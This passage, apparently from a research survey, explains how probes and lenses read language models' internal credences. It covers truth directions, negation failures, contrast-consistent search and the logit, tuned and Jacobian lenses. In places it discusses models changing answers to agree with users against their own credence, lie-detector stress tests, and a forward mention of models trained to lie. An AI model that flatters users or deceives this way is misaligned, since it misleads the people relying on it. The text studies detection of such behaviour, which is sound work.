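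AUROC does not depend on a cut-off, which is useful when a probe's readings are all too high or too low. But a probe that gave every true statement 0.91 and every false one 0.90 would have an AUROC of 1, even though its readings should not be treated as credences. AUROC also does not measure whether the readings for a statement and its negation add up to 1.

### The trouble with "not"

Azaria and Mitchell's neural network classified statements on unseen topics as true or false with an average accuracy of 71% using activations from OPT-6.7B and 83% using those from Llama-2-7B, taking the best layer of each. OPT-6.7B itself was only about 54% accurate when given a few labelled examples and asked directly. Its activations seemed to contain information about truth that was missing from its answers.

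Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for the larger LLaMA-30B and tried them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Depending on the layer, accuracy was 81% to 83% on scientific facts but 37% to 41% on their negations. They then added the original facts and a set of negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose to only 53% to 60%.

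Scores well below 50% are informative, because a probe with no relevant signal would be right about half the time. These probes detected a feature that correlates with truth in ordinary sentences and with falsehood in negated ones. Marks and Tegmark suggested that this feature might be close association between words. For example, "Paris" and "France" are as closely associated in the false statement "Paris is not in France" as in the true statement "Paris is in France".

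*The Geometry of Truth* reports more encouraging results for larger models. In Llama-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In Llama-2-70B, both kinds of statement separated along a common direction. Training on statements together with their opposites also made probes transfer better. In both models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers were over 95% accurate on statements about Spanish translations, even though the two sets of statements have almost nothing in common apart from being true or false.

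Bürger and colleagues explained the negation failure with two directions instead of one. They approximated the activation for a statement on topic i as:

a = μᵢ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

Here μᵢ is the average activation for the topic, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does so only when the statement is affirmative, and negation reverses it, so that it then points towards falsehood.

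For affirmative statements, going from false to true changes the activation by 2(t_G + t_P). For negated statements the change is 2(t_G − t_P). A probe trained only on affirmative statements will point roughly along t_G + t_P, so its success on negated ones depends on this product:

(t_G + t_P)·(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_P is longer than t_G, the product is negative and the probe scores false negated statements above true ones, as Levinstein and Herrmann observed. If the two are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. Training on both affirmative and negated statements and estimating t_G separately fixes both problems.

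Bürger and colleagues built a classifier from t_G and a second direction that marks whether a sentence is negated, so the cut-off can differ between affirmative and negated sentences. On unseen topics, this classifier and logistic regression trained on the same affirmative and negated statements were both about 94% accurate. The classifier did somewhat better on statements joined by "and" or "or", with 75% accuracy against 70% for logistic regression. On 104 clear-cut lies and truthful replies that Llama-3-8B had written in short role-play scenarios, the classifier was 95% accurate and logistic regression 79%.

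### Is the probe or the model at fault?

In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared all four classifiers across eight Llama models. Activations have thousands of coordinates, and a flexible enough classifier can find patterns in noise, so they first checked whether a probe could find a truth direction in a model that had learned nothing. They replaced the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with random numbers and trained probes on statements about animals. AUROC on held-out statements was 0.50 for logistic regression and the SVM, 0.52 for the neural network and 0.58 for the mass-mean probe. With the real weights, all four scored 1.0.

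This control shows that the separation comes from the model's training and not from the probe. The separation could still reflect which words commonly occur together rather than truth, since a model would also learn those patterns in training.

Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements from each of six topics and tested them on negations of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if AUROC was above 0.5.

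| Model | Successful topics |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B and its chat version | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B and its chat version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B and its instruction-tuned version | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

The choice of classifier made little difference from Llama-2-13B-Chat upwards. Bao and colleagues conclude that the inconsistency lies in weaker models themselves, and that simple probes are good enough when a model represents truth consistently. The pattern across models supports this, but the threshold for success was an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level. A probe with an AUROC of 0.55 would pass even though it ranked the false statement above the true one in 45% of pairs. Success on all six topics therefore means only that a probe did better than guessing on each, which is far from a usable reading of a negated claim.

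The choice of layer may also explain some of the failures, since Bao and colleagues used only one layer per model. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on statements about which country a city is in. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements. On negated versions, their AUROC was close to 0 from layers 4 to 10, but they handled negation well by the middle layers.

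The relative importance of Bürger and colleagues' two directions, t_P and t_G, changes across layers. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variation and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers t_G accounted for the larger share. Bürger and colleagues and Bao and colleagues had both probed models of this size at layer 12. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the two-dimensional picture as one stage in a transition across layers, not a fixed property of how models represent truth. Good results on held-out statements of the same form are not enough to choose a layer.

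### From statements to compound claims and questions

Bao and colleagues also tested, mostly with Llama-3.1-8B, whether probes trained on atomic statements work on longer inputs. All four classifiers scored above 0.5 on statements joined by "and" or "or" in every topic. They did notably worse on "or" statements in three of the six topics.

The same probes transferred to question answering. Bao and colleagues paired each multiple-choice question from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with one right and one wrong answer, and sampled the model's own answers to trivia questions from TriviaQA. The probes beat chance on both, and adding worked examples to the prompt generally helped. On MMLU, including wrong answers in some of the examples made little difference. Probes trained directly on MMLU generally had a lower AUROC than those trained on simple statements, which is some evidence that plain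 facts are good training material. The probes also worked on questions about a supplied passage, where an answer is correct if it matches the text.

A more practical test used the probe to filter the model's sampled trivia answers, about 55% of which were correct. Keeping only answers with a reading above 0.5 retained 80% of them and raised the share that were correct to 64%, so more than a third of the accepted answers were still wrong. These figures imply that about a fifth of the rejected answers were correct.

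### More realistic falsehoods

Many false statements in the early datasets are absurd. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, give the example "The zebra uses flying for locomotion", which a language model would be unlikely to write. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiments and got nearly the same results, then made the falsehoods harder to detect in two ways.

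One dataset used false statements with low perplexity, meaning that the model assigned their wording a high probability, and left out facts the model seemed not to have learned. Probe accuracy for Llama-2-7B was still 74% to 77%, depending on the training data, down from 83%, so the probes had evidently relied on more than how improbable the false statements were.

The other dataset consisted of statements the models had generated. Servedio and colleagues asked each model some TriviaQA questions ten times each, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept the questions that the model got right about half the time. Averaged over the quiz sources, the probes' accuracy was 56% to 59% for Llama-2-7B and 56% to 58% for OPT-6.7B, depending on the layer. These probes had been trained on the same kind of generated statement, so unfamiliar wording can't fully explain their low accuracy.

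Servedio and colleagues took the mixture of right and wrong answers as a sign that the model knew the fact but sometimes hallucinated. It could also mean that the model was undecided, in which case even a perfect measurement of its credence would not separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Bao and colleagues did not restrict their trivia questions to those with mixed answers, and they used a newer model. These differences may explain why their results look better.

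*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) offers a more specific explanation for such failures. A model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because the name and the city often appear together. It would use the same association to answer correctly that Obama studied in Chicago. Its activations might then be very similar in both cases, although only one answer is true.

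To test this, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They labelled a wrong answer "associated" if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and "unassociated" otherwise. For LLaMA-3-8B, existing detection methods distinguished unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93, compared with 0.48 to 0.69 for associated errors. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects, as measured by Wikipedia page views, and 1% of answers about the least popular.

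Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned about the subject, rather than whether the result is true. They tested short factual completions in two fairly small models, so the finding may not hold for the strongest current systems. It is still a serious worry for the migraine argument, because "magnesium" and "migraine" often appear together in health writing, and a high reading for the first premise could reflect that association alone.

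### Harder statements and other kinds of truth

In a 2026 study, Poulis and colleagues kept the subject matter fixed and increased the number of steps needed to check a claim. Probes trained on single facts about cities worked well on negations and on pairs of facts joined by "and". They did much worse on claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list of five. Training on a two-city version hardly helped, giving an AUROC of 0.57 on the five-city lists. Probes trained on the five-city lists reached 0.82, so the model's internal representations did carry some information about whether these claims were true, but along a different direction from the one found with simpler statements.

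Probes showed a similar decline on arithmetic. Those trained on sums with one operation did worse on sums with two, and worse still on sums with three. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could solve the harder sums, so some of the decline may be due to the models not knowing the answers rather than to a failure of the probes.

The wording around a statement also affected the truth direction. In the early and middle layers, adding "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact made the direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. With such instructions, probes trained on one-step arithmetic transferred perfectly to simple facts about cities. Anyone applying a probe should therefore use the same prompt as in training.

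*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: truth by definition, by observation, by logic, within a work of fiction and as a matter of ethics. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. Such probes did little better than chance (AUROC of about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user.

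A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one of them, including those changed answers. Ying and colleagues therefore argue that poor transfer does not prove that a general truth direction is missing. A probe trained on one kind of statement may mix the general direction with others that work only for that kind. To predict how well a probe would transfer, they compared its direction w_A with the direction w_B of a probe trained on the new data:

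cos(w_A, w_B) = w_AᵀΣw_B / (√(w_AᵀΣw_A) · √(w_BᵀΣw_B))

Here Σ is the covariance of the test activations, so the comparison gives little weight to directions along which those activations barely vary. This measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Calculating it requires a probe for the new data, and training that probe requires labels, which are usually unavailable.

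Ying and colleagues also steered the model by pushing its activations along the directions they found. Steering along directions specific to one kind of statement made the model more confident in correct answers, but steering along the general direction made it slightly worse. This is a problem for measuring credences, because the direction that transfers best may not be the one the model uses.

### What else a probe may track

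The most obvious alternative explanation for a probe's success is that it detects how probable the text is, rather than whether it is true. True sentences are often more probable than false ones, although Azaria and Mitchell noted that a sentence's probability also depends heavily on its length and on how common its words are. Marks and Tegmark found that, for Llama-2-70B, truth and text probability correlated at 0.85 for statements about cities and at −0.63 for their negations, since after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still gives "France" a higher probability than any other country. They then trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings of non-factual text. These probes separated true from false statements well where true statements tended to be more probable, but did worse than chance on some datasets where they did not. A probe that handles both kinds of statement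 must therefore be using something besides probability.

Marks and Tegmark's intervention experiment complicates this conclusion. They added mass-mean directions to Llama-2-13B's activations to make the model treat false translations as true. The direction for likely text scored 0.70, not far below the 0.85 for the direction trained on statements about cities and their negations. They could not explain why the likely-text direction scored so high.

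More recent tests deliberately put truth in conflict with other properties. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) evaluated eight linear probes from earlier work. In one test, the prompt contained wrongly answered examples and a scoring rule that rewarded wrong answers, which made a false answer more probable than the true one. In another, truth conflicted with obedience. The model was told to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets, and the probe had to prefer "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, to the wrong but correctly formatted "[11]". The third test involved a character with a false belief. Each probe failed at least one of the three tests.

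von Klinski and colleagues also trained a linear probe of their own on elementary facts, together with answers that conflicted with instructions, and it passed all three. The probes differed mainly in their training data, so the choice of examples seems to matter more than the choice of classifier. But this approach removes only the confusions that researchers have thought of.

It is harder to rule out that a probe tracks common opinion instead of truth, because the two almost never differ on settled facts. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit, and Bao and colleagues think their probes probably capture an overlap between widely accepted beliefs and facts. Common opinion and truth can differ on whether magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk. The model may also have no view on that claim, which is one reason some researchers add a third class. A fairer test set would include falsehoods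 most people believe and truths few have heard of, and would use only statements for which we have independent evidence of what the model knows.

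## Probes trained without labels, from consistency alone

A probe trained on human labels may track common opinion instead of truth, and claims that nobody can check have no reliable labels. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed replacing labels with the probability rule that the credences in a statement and its negation should add up to 1. They expected few features of a model other than truth to follow this rule.

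### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), starts with a set of yes-or-no questions and writes out each one with both answers:

- Does magnesium deficiency raise migraine risk? Yes
- Does magnesium deficiency raise migraine risk? No

The first version asserts the claim x and the second denies it. Researchers record the model's activation at the last token of each. These activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that only detected the word "Yes" would output 1 for the first version and 0 for the second on every question, so its outputs would add up to 1. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" version and the average "No" activation from every "No" version.

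A linear probe with a sigmoid then turns the two vectors into two numbers, p(x) and p(not x). Training adjusts the probe to minimise the average of this loss over all the questions:

L = (p(x) − (1 − p(not x)))² + min(p(x), p(not x))²

The first term penalizes inconsistency and is zero when the two numbers add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalizes low confidence and is small only when one of the numbers is close to 0.

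| p(x) | p(not x) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final reading is the average of p(x) and 1 − p(not x), which is 0.75 for the first row.

Swapping p(x) and p(not x) leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS sorts claims into two groups without identifying which group is the true one. In their tests, Burns and colleagues chose the assignment that gave the higher accuracy, which requires labels. They also suggest identifying the groups without labels by joining a statement from each with "and". The combined statement should be false, so the group CCS puts it in should be the false one.

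Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS was 71.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after an adjustment for bias towards one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a list of absurdly wrong answers before each question. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS applied to the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The result suggests that a probe can recover information missing from the output, although the list may just have confused UnifiedQA, since lists of correct answers had similar effects. The list hardly affected most of the models. None of the tests involved a model that was lying deliberately.

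### Why the loss disfavours uncertainty

Suppose a model's credence in a claim is c, and a probe reads it perfectly, so that p(x) = c and p(not x) = 1 − c. The consistency term is zero, but the confidence term remains:

L = min(c, 1 − c)²

A credence of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01, one of 0.6 gives 0.16 and one of 0.5 gives 0.25. The probe would have a lower loss if it misreported all three as 1. An incoherent reading can also have a lower loss than a coherent one. If p(x) is 0.6, the coherent value of 0.4 for p(not x) gives a loss of 0.16, but a value of 0.2 gives 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08.

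Training can also lower the loss by making the probe's readings more extreme, without the probe learning anything new about a claim. Multiplying its raw scores by five changes readings of 0.6 and 0.4 to about 0.88 and 0.12. They still add up to 1, but the loss falls from 0.16 to about 0.01. If the probe were trained with labels, by logistic regression, exaggeration like this would raise the loss. When 70% of the statements with a certain kind of activation are true, such a probe does best by giving them 0.7. CCS has no penalty for exaggeration, so it is better suited to sorting claims into true and false than to measuring degrees of belief. Burns and colleagues list calibration as future work.

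The original loss has a separate downward bias, because its confidence term rewards outputs near 0 but not outputs near 1. If a probe had to give the same output for every input, 0.4 would minimize the loss. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) corrects this bias by including 1 − p(x) and 1 − p(not x) in the minimum. For a consistent pair, the corrected term is still min(c, 1 − c)², so it still penalizes uncertainty.

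### Other features that satisfy the rule

Farquhar and colleagues mainly object that consistency does not single out knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it mentions magnesium. Suppose a probe outputs 1 for the "Yes" version and 0 for the "No" version when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. Each pair of outputs adds up to 1 and every output is confident, so the loss is zero. They prove that this holds for any such property. The proof does not show that a linear probe could compute the property or that training would find such a probe, so they also ran experiments.

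In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues used CCS to judge whether film reviews were positive or negative from the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. They added text describing Alice, an expert whose answers everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion of each review. CCS recovered the sentiment of the reviews without this text, but when it was added, CCS accurately predicted Alice's opinion and failed to predict the sentiment.

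Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe may have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt, rather than what Alice believed. Either way, it did not measure the model's own view of the review. With an instruction-tuned model, they had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear result.

Two methods that ignore consistency made the same mistake. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and PCA agreed more often than their accuracies would predict. This suggests that both find whatever most prominently distinguishes the pairs, which is often truth in ordinary datasets.

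Schouten and Bloem (2025) tested this explanation in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* by removing each term of the loss in turn. On five datasets where CCS worked well with Llama-2-7B, its average accuracy ranged from 87% to 100%. With the confidence term alone, the range was 81% to 100%, and with the consistency term alone, it was only 60% to 70%. The confidence term is therefore largely responsible for CCS's accuracy, even though it also makes CCS unsuitable for measuring uncertainty. They found that this term steers the probe towards directions with high variance.

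### Attempts to rescue the method

Burns argued in 2022 that a model would contain only a few truth-like features, so researchers could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt there would be so few, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people.

In *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) try to remove distracting features before training the probe. They sort the activations into clusters and normalise each cluster separately, which improved accuracy in several settings.

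Schouten and Bloem instead try to find all the features on which the pairs differ. They add the two activations in each pair. The two activations cancel along any direction where they are opposites, so the sums vary much less along that direction than the activations do. Ranking directions by how much the variation drops shows whether the pairs differ on only one feature.

Schouten and Bloem found two notable directions on COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects. They read examples and found that the first tracked whether an answer described something pleasant or unpleasant. They used labels to confirm the second, which predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, compared with a median of 55% and a maximum of 68% for CCS. Their method is a useful diagnostic, but people still have to decide which direction represents truth, and a direction alone does not give a probability.

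*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses Llama 3.1 models to compare CCS with other label-free methods and with probes trained on labelled but much easier statements. When a character in the prompt endorsed one of two solutions to a maths problem, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. On statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, nearly all the methods sorted them by political leaning even when the prompt asked about factual accuracy.

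Canavan and colleagues also tested directly whether probes give intermediate credences, by mixing maths solutions with political claims about what ought to be done. The political claims have no agreed answer, so their scores should have stayed near the middle while the maths scores moved to the extremes. But the maths solutions accounted for less than 60% of the spread in scores under every method, where 50% would mean both kinds of claim were equally spread out. Probes trained on easy labelled statements also failed, so the confidence term in CCS cannot be the only cause of the failure. Combining CCS with easy labels, or combining many probes, helped in some tests but not reliably.

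The normalisation step can also fail when every claim in the training set is true. All the "Yes" versions are then true and all the "No" versions false, so subtracting each group's average can remove the signal for truth along with the signal for wording. CCS did significantly worse when Canavan and colleagues trained it only on correct maths solutions, though surprisingly, training it only on incorrect ones did no harm. The premises of an argument would be a poor training set if nearly all of them were true, and researchers without labels might not realise that they were.

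### Coherence across many probes

CCS compares one statement with its negation, using one probe. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, extend the idea to many probes, wordings and statements. They call a set of readings coherent if a single probability distribution could produce all of them. The incoherence of a set q₁, …, qₙ is its distance from the nearest coherent set p₁, …, pₙ:

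I(q) = min Σᵢ 2(pᵢ − qᵢ)²

For the readings 0.8 and 0.3 in the table, the nearest coherent pair is 0.75 and 0.25. The incoherence is 2(0.05)² + 2(0.05)² = 0.01, the same as the consistency term in CCS. The incoherence and the consistency term are equal for any statement and its negation. Hess and Levine also consider other distance measures, including some based on logarithmic scoring.

Hess and Levine propose training a separate probe on each of several layers and giving each probe several wordings of every claim. Suppose three probes all assign 0.5 to the premise "Many migraine patients are deficient in magnesium". Their incoherence is 0, and Hess and Levine would count this as a coherent belief at 50%. If the probes assigned 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the average would still be 0.5, but the incoherence would be 2(0.4² + 0² + 0.4²) = 0.64. The model might have no belief about the premise, or it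 might have one that the probes failed to find. Adding logically related statements, such as conjunctions, would make the test stricter.

Training probes to minimise incoherence alone would still allow them to output 0.5 for every statement and its negation. Hess and Levine therefore add a penalty for indecisiveness, for which one option is entropy. For a single claim with a coherent credence c, this is:

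J(c) = −c ln c − (1 − c) ln(1 − c)

This is highest at c = 0.5, so the bias against uncertainty returns. They suggest that a logarithmic distance might make the penalty unnecessary, but only because that distance already favours confident readings. Random noise in a probe's raw score changes the sigmoid's output most when that output is near 0.5, which makes uncertain readings look less coherent.

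Hess and Levine did not train such probes on a language model. Farquhar and colleagues also expect that stricter consistency rules would not exclude representations of other people's beliefs, which can be as coherent as the model's own. The measure may be more useful for checking probes trained another way, because it then needs no penalty for indecisiveness.

### Harmful statements and their opposites

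*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses CCS to test whether models internally separate harmful statements from safe ones. Its polarity-aware version keeps the original loss and adds two measures. Each pair consists of a safe statement s, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields", and a harmful one h, such as "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" and "No" in turn to each statement produces four readings.

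The first measure, Polar Consistency, compares agreement with the safe statement and rejection of the harmful one. It is near 0 when they match, and negative when the preference for one statement reverses between the "Yes" and "No" versions. The second, the Contradiction Index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = p(s, Yes) · p(h, Yes) + p(s, No) · p(h, No)

If the "Yes" readings are 0.92 and 0.11 and the "No" readings are 0.08 and 0.89, the index is 0.17.

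Sadiekh and colleagues tested 16 models with 110 million to 9 billion parameters. One dataset contained only pairs that differed by negation, and another also included pairs with different wording. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In models with at least 2 billion parameters, scores on the two real datasets differed by an average of 0.03 in Polar Consistency and 0.07 in the Contradiction Index. Replacing "not" changed these scores by 0.27 and 0.32, which suggests the readings depended on the meaning of the negation. In these larger models, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with 1.6% in smaller ones. Instruction-tuned models had higher accuracy and fewer contradictions.

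These results do not establish that the probes measured belief. A probe that detected social approval would also separate the statements and respond to "not", and its accuracy might well improve with instruction tuning. The Contradiction Index also rises with uncertainty, even when the readings are coherent. If a model has credence c in a safe statement and 1 − c in its negation, accurate readings give an index of 2c(1 − c), which is 0.18 when c is 0.9 and 0.5 when c is 0.5. Sadiekh and colleagues caution that their scores are not probabilities in the classical sense.

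## Decoding intermediate layers with the logit lens, tuned lens and Jacobian lens

The statements researchers train a probe on strongly affect what it measures. A lens reduces this dependence by reusing the step that turns the model's final activation into token probabilities. It applies that step, sometimes with an adjustment, to an activation from an earlier layer. If the input is a statement followed by the question "True or false?", the probability the lens gives to "True" can serve as a rough credence, and researchers don't have to label any statements.

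### The logit lens

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the final activation is the activation at layer l plus everything that later layers add:

h_final = hₗ + fₗ + fₗ₊₁ + …

The logit lens ignores the later additions and decodes hₗ as if it were the final activation:

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(hₗ))

Here W_U is the model's output matrix, which has one row for each token, and norm is the rescaling the model applies just before multiplying by W_U.

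The logit lens requires no training and works reasonably well on GPT-2, but poorly on several other models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had most recently read. The lens's average probabilities also differed from those of the final layer, by 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differed by 0.0068 bits.

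Belrose and colleagues argue that this bias means we cannot treat the readings at successive layers as a belief that the model updates. A rational agent's credence should not move in a direction that others can predict. If the lens gives "True" too little probability at layer 10 for every statement, the reading will tend to rise by the final layer, but that rise would not be evidence that the model's credence has increased.

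### The tuned lens

The tuned lens corrects the activation before decoding it:

tuned lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Aₗhₗ + bₗ))

The matrix Aₗ and the vector bₗ are different for each layer. The matrix allows for layers that represent the same feature along different directions, and the vector makes up for whatever later layers add on average. Belrose and colleagues learned both from ordinary text, leaving the model itself unchanged. They minimised the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's final probabilities pₖ and the lens's probabilities qₖ:

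D = Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ/qₖ)

For example, suppose the final output gives "True" 0.9 and "False" 0.1. A lens that gives each word 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.37, and one that gives 0.9 and 0.1 has a divergence of 0. The second lens gets the better score even if the model's credence at that layer was still near 0.5.

The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better at every depth. A lens trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, with little loss of accuracy. When Belrose and colleagues removed the directions that most affected the lens's predictions, the model's own output also tended to change disproportionately. This is some evidence that the lens relies on features the model uses.

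### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, proposed a lens based on cause and effect. They ask how a small change to an activation would change the model's final activations. The answer is a matrix of derivatives called a Jacobian, which they average over many contexts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₗ,t

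Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W_U · norm(Jₗhₗ))

The average covers 1,000 prompts, every position t in each prompt, and every position t′ from t onwards. If raising the first number in the activation by 0.01 raises the second number in the final activation by 0.02 on average, the corresponding entry of Jₗ is 2. Replacing Jₗ with the identity matrix gives the logit lens. Because the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words that the activation tends to make the model write at some point, not necessarily next.

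In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens returned "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, although the model wrote only the sentence. Readings from roughly the first third of the layers were mostly noise, and the last few layers gave the next word of the sentence instead.

They also used the lens to change what the model reported. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping the "Soccer" lens direction with the "Rugby" one changed its answer to rugby. Across many categories, such swaps moved the new item into the model's top five candidate answers in 88% of trials. They then split the model's representation of each concept into a part made of lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of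 trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

Each lens direction corresponds to a single token, so the basic method has no direction for a concept such as "magnesium deficiency". Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions to longer phrases. But even a complete list of active concepts would not identify a claim, as Chalmers's example of "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" showed. Asking "True or false?" about a given statement largely avoids this problem, because the prompt supplies the claim and the lens is needed only to compare two short words.

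An independent test on GPT-2 found no advantage for the Jacobian lens over the logit lens. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the model's own top prediction for the next token. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium, with a near tie at the remaining layer. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting tokens up to five positions ahead, a task closer to its purpose. These models are very small by current standards, and GPT-2 is unusually well suited to the logit lens. Another group reproduced several of the original findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, so the GPT-2 result may not apply to larger models.

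### The "True or false?" reading

To read a credence with any of these lenses, one can give the model a prompt such as "Magnesium deficiency raises migraine risk. True or false? Answer:" and record the activation at the last token, where the model is about to answer. One then decodes this activation at each layer and calculates:

reading = p(True) / [p(True) + p(False)]

Suppose the decoded logits are 2.0 for "True" and 0.5 for "False". Since e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 is about 1.65, the reading is 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65), or about 0.82. The other tokens cancel out, and only the difference between the two logits matters:

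reading = σ(2.0 − 0.5) = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82

This has almost the same form as a linear probe. A token's logit is its row of the output matrix multiplied by the normalised activation, so the logit lens reading is:

σ((u_True − u_False) · norm(hₗ))

u_True and u_False are the output matrix's rows for the words "True" and "False". The reading is in effect a probe whose direction comes from that matrix instead of from labelled statements. It therefore can't pick up quirks of a training set, but it can pick up anything else that makes a model favour one word over the other. Like a probe's outputs, its outputs aren't guaranteed to be calibrated.

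Here is how the reading might change across the layers of a 32-layer model, with invented numbers:

| Layer | Logit of "True" | Logit of "False" | Reading | p(True) + p(False) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| 32 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

At layer 10, the two words together have a probability of only 0.0001, so the reading of 0.45 may reflect only a slight bias in the lens towards "False". Rescaling hides how small that total is, so the last column is worth reporting alongside the reading. Choosing between 0.82 and 0.95 is harder. One could pick the layer that works best on statements with known answers, but that would require the labels that the lens was supposed to make unnecessary.

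The question put to a model can change what a lens shows for the same passage. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 one passage with two different questions. When they asked for the next word, the model correctly supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared among the top lens tokens for the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, words meaning "adjective" appeared at three positions. The model evidently used the information in both cases, but the label appeared only when the question required it. Similarly, a lens might show neither "True" nor "False" while a model processes a health column, even if the model has credences in the column's claims. Adding "True or false?" could make those credences visible to the lens, or it could prompt a judgement that the model would not otherwise have made.

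### Beliefs that the output does not express

A tuned lens is trained to predict the model's output, which is a problem if the output differs from what the model believes. Suppose a user is convinced that supplements correct magnesium deficiency, and the model is about to agree despite its low credence in the claim. A middle layer might represent both the low credence and the upcoming agreement. Training rewards the lens for using the agreement, so a reading of 0.95 might reflect the model's answer rather than its credence. Gurnee and colleagues found that on prompts with unspoken intermediate steps, the tuned lens tended to "skip ahead" to the output, and they considered it less useful than the logit lens and the Jacobian lens.

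Those lenses have a milder version of the same problem. The logit lens decodes along the directions that the final layer uses to choose words, and the Jacobian lens measures effects on words the model might write. None of the three lenses is likely to detect a belief that doesn't influence the model's text in any context. A later section covers models trained to lie, which are a harder test.

There is evidence that middle layers can hold better information than the output. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, had models classify text, for example by sentiment, after showing them examples with systematically wrong labels. They used the logit lens to decode each layer's answer. GPT-J's accuracy, averaged over 14 datasets, was 37.4% when they ran the whole model and 47.7% when they stopped after layer 16. With correctly labelled examples, stopping early made little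 difference (64.0%, compared with 65.5% for the whole model).

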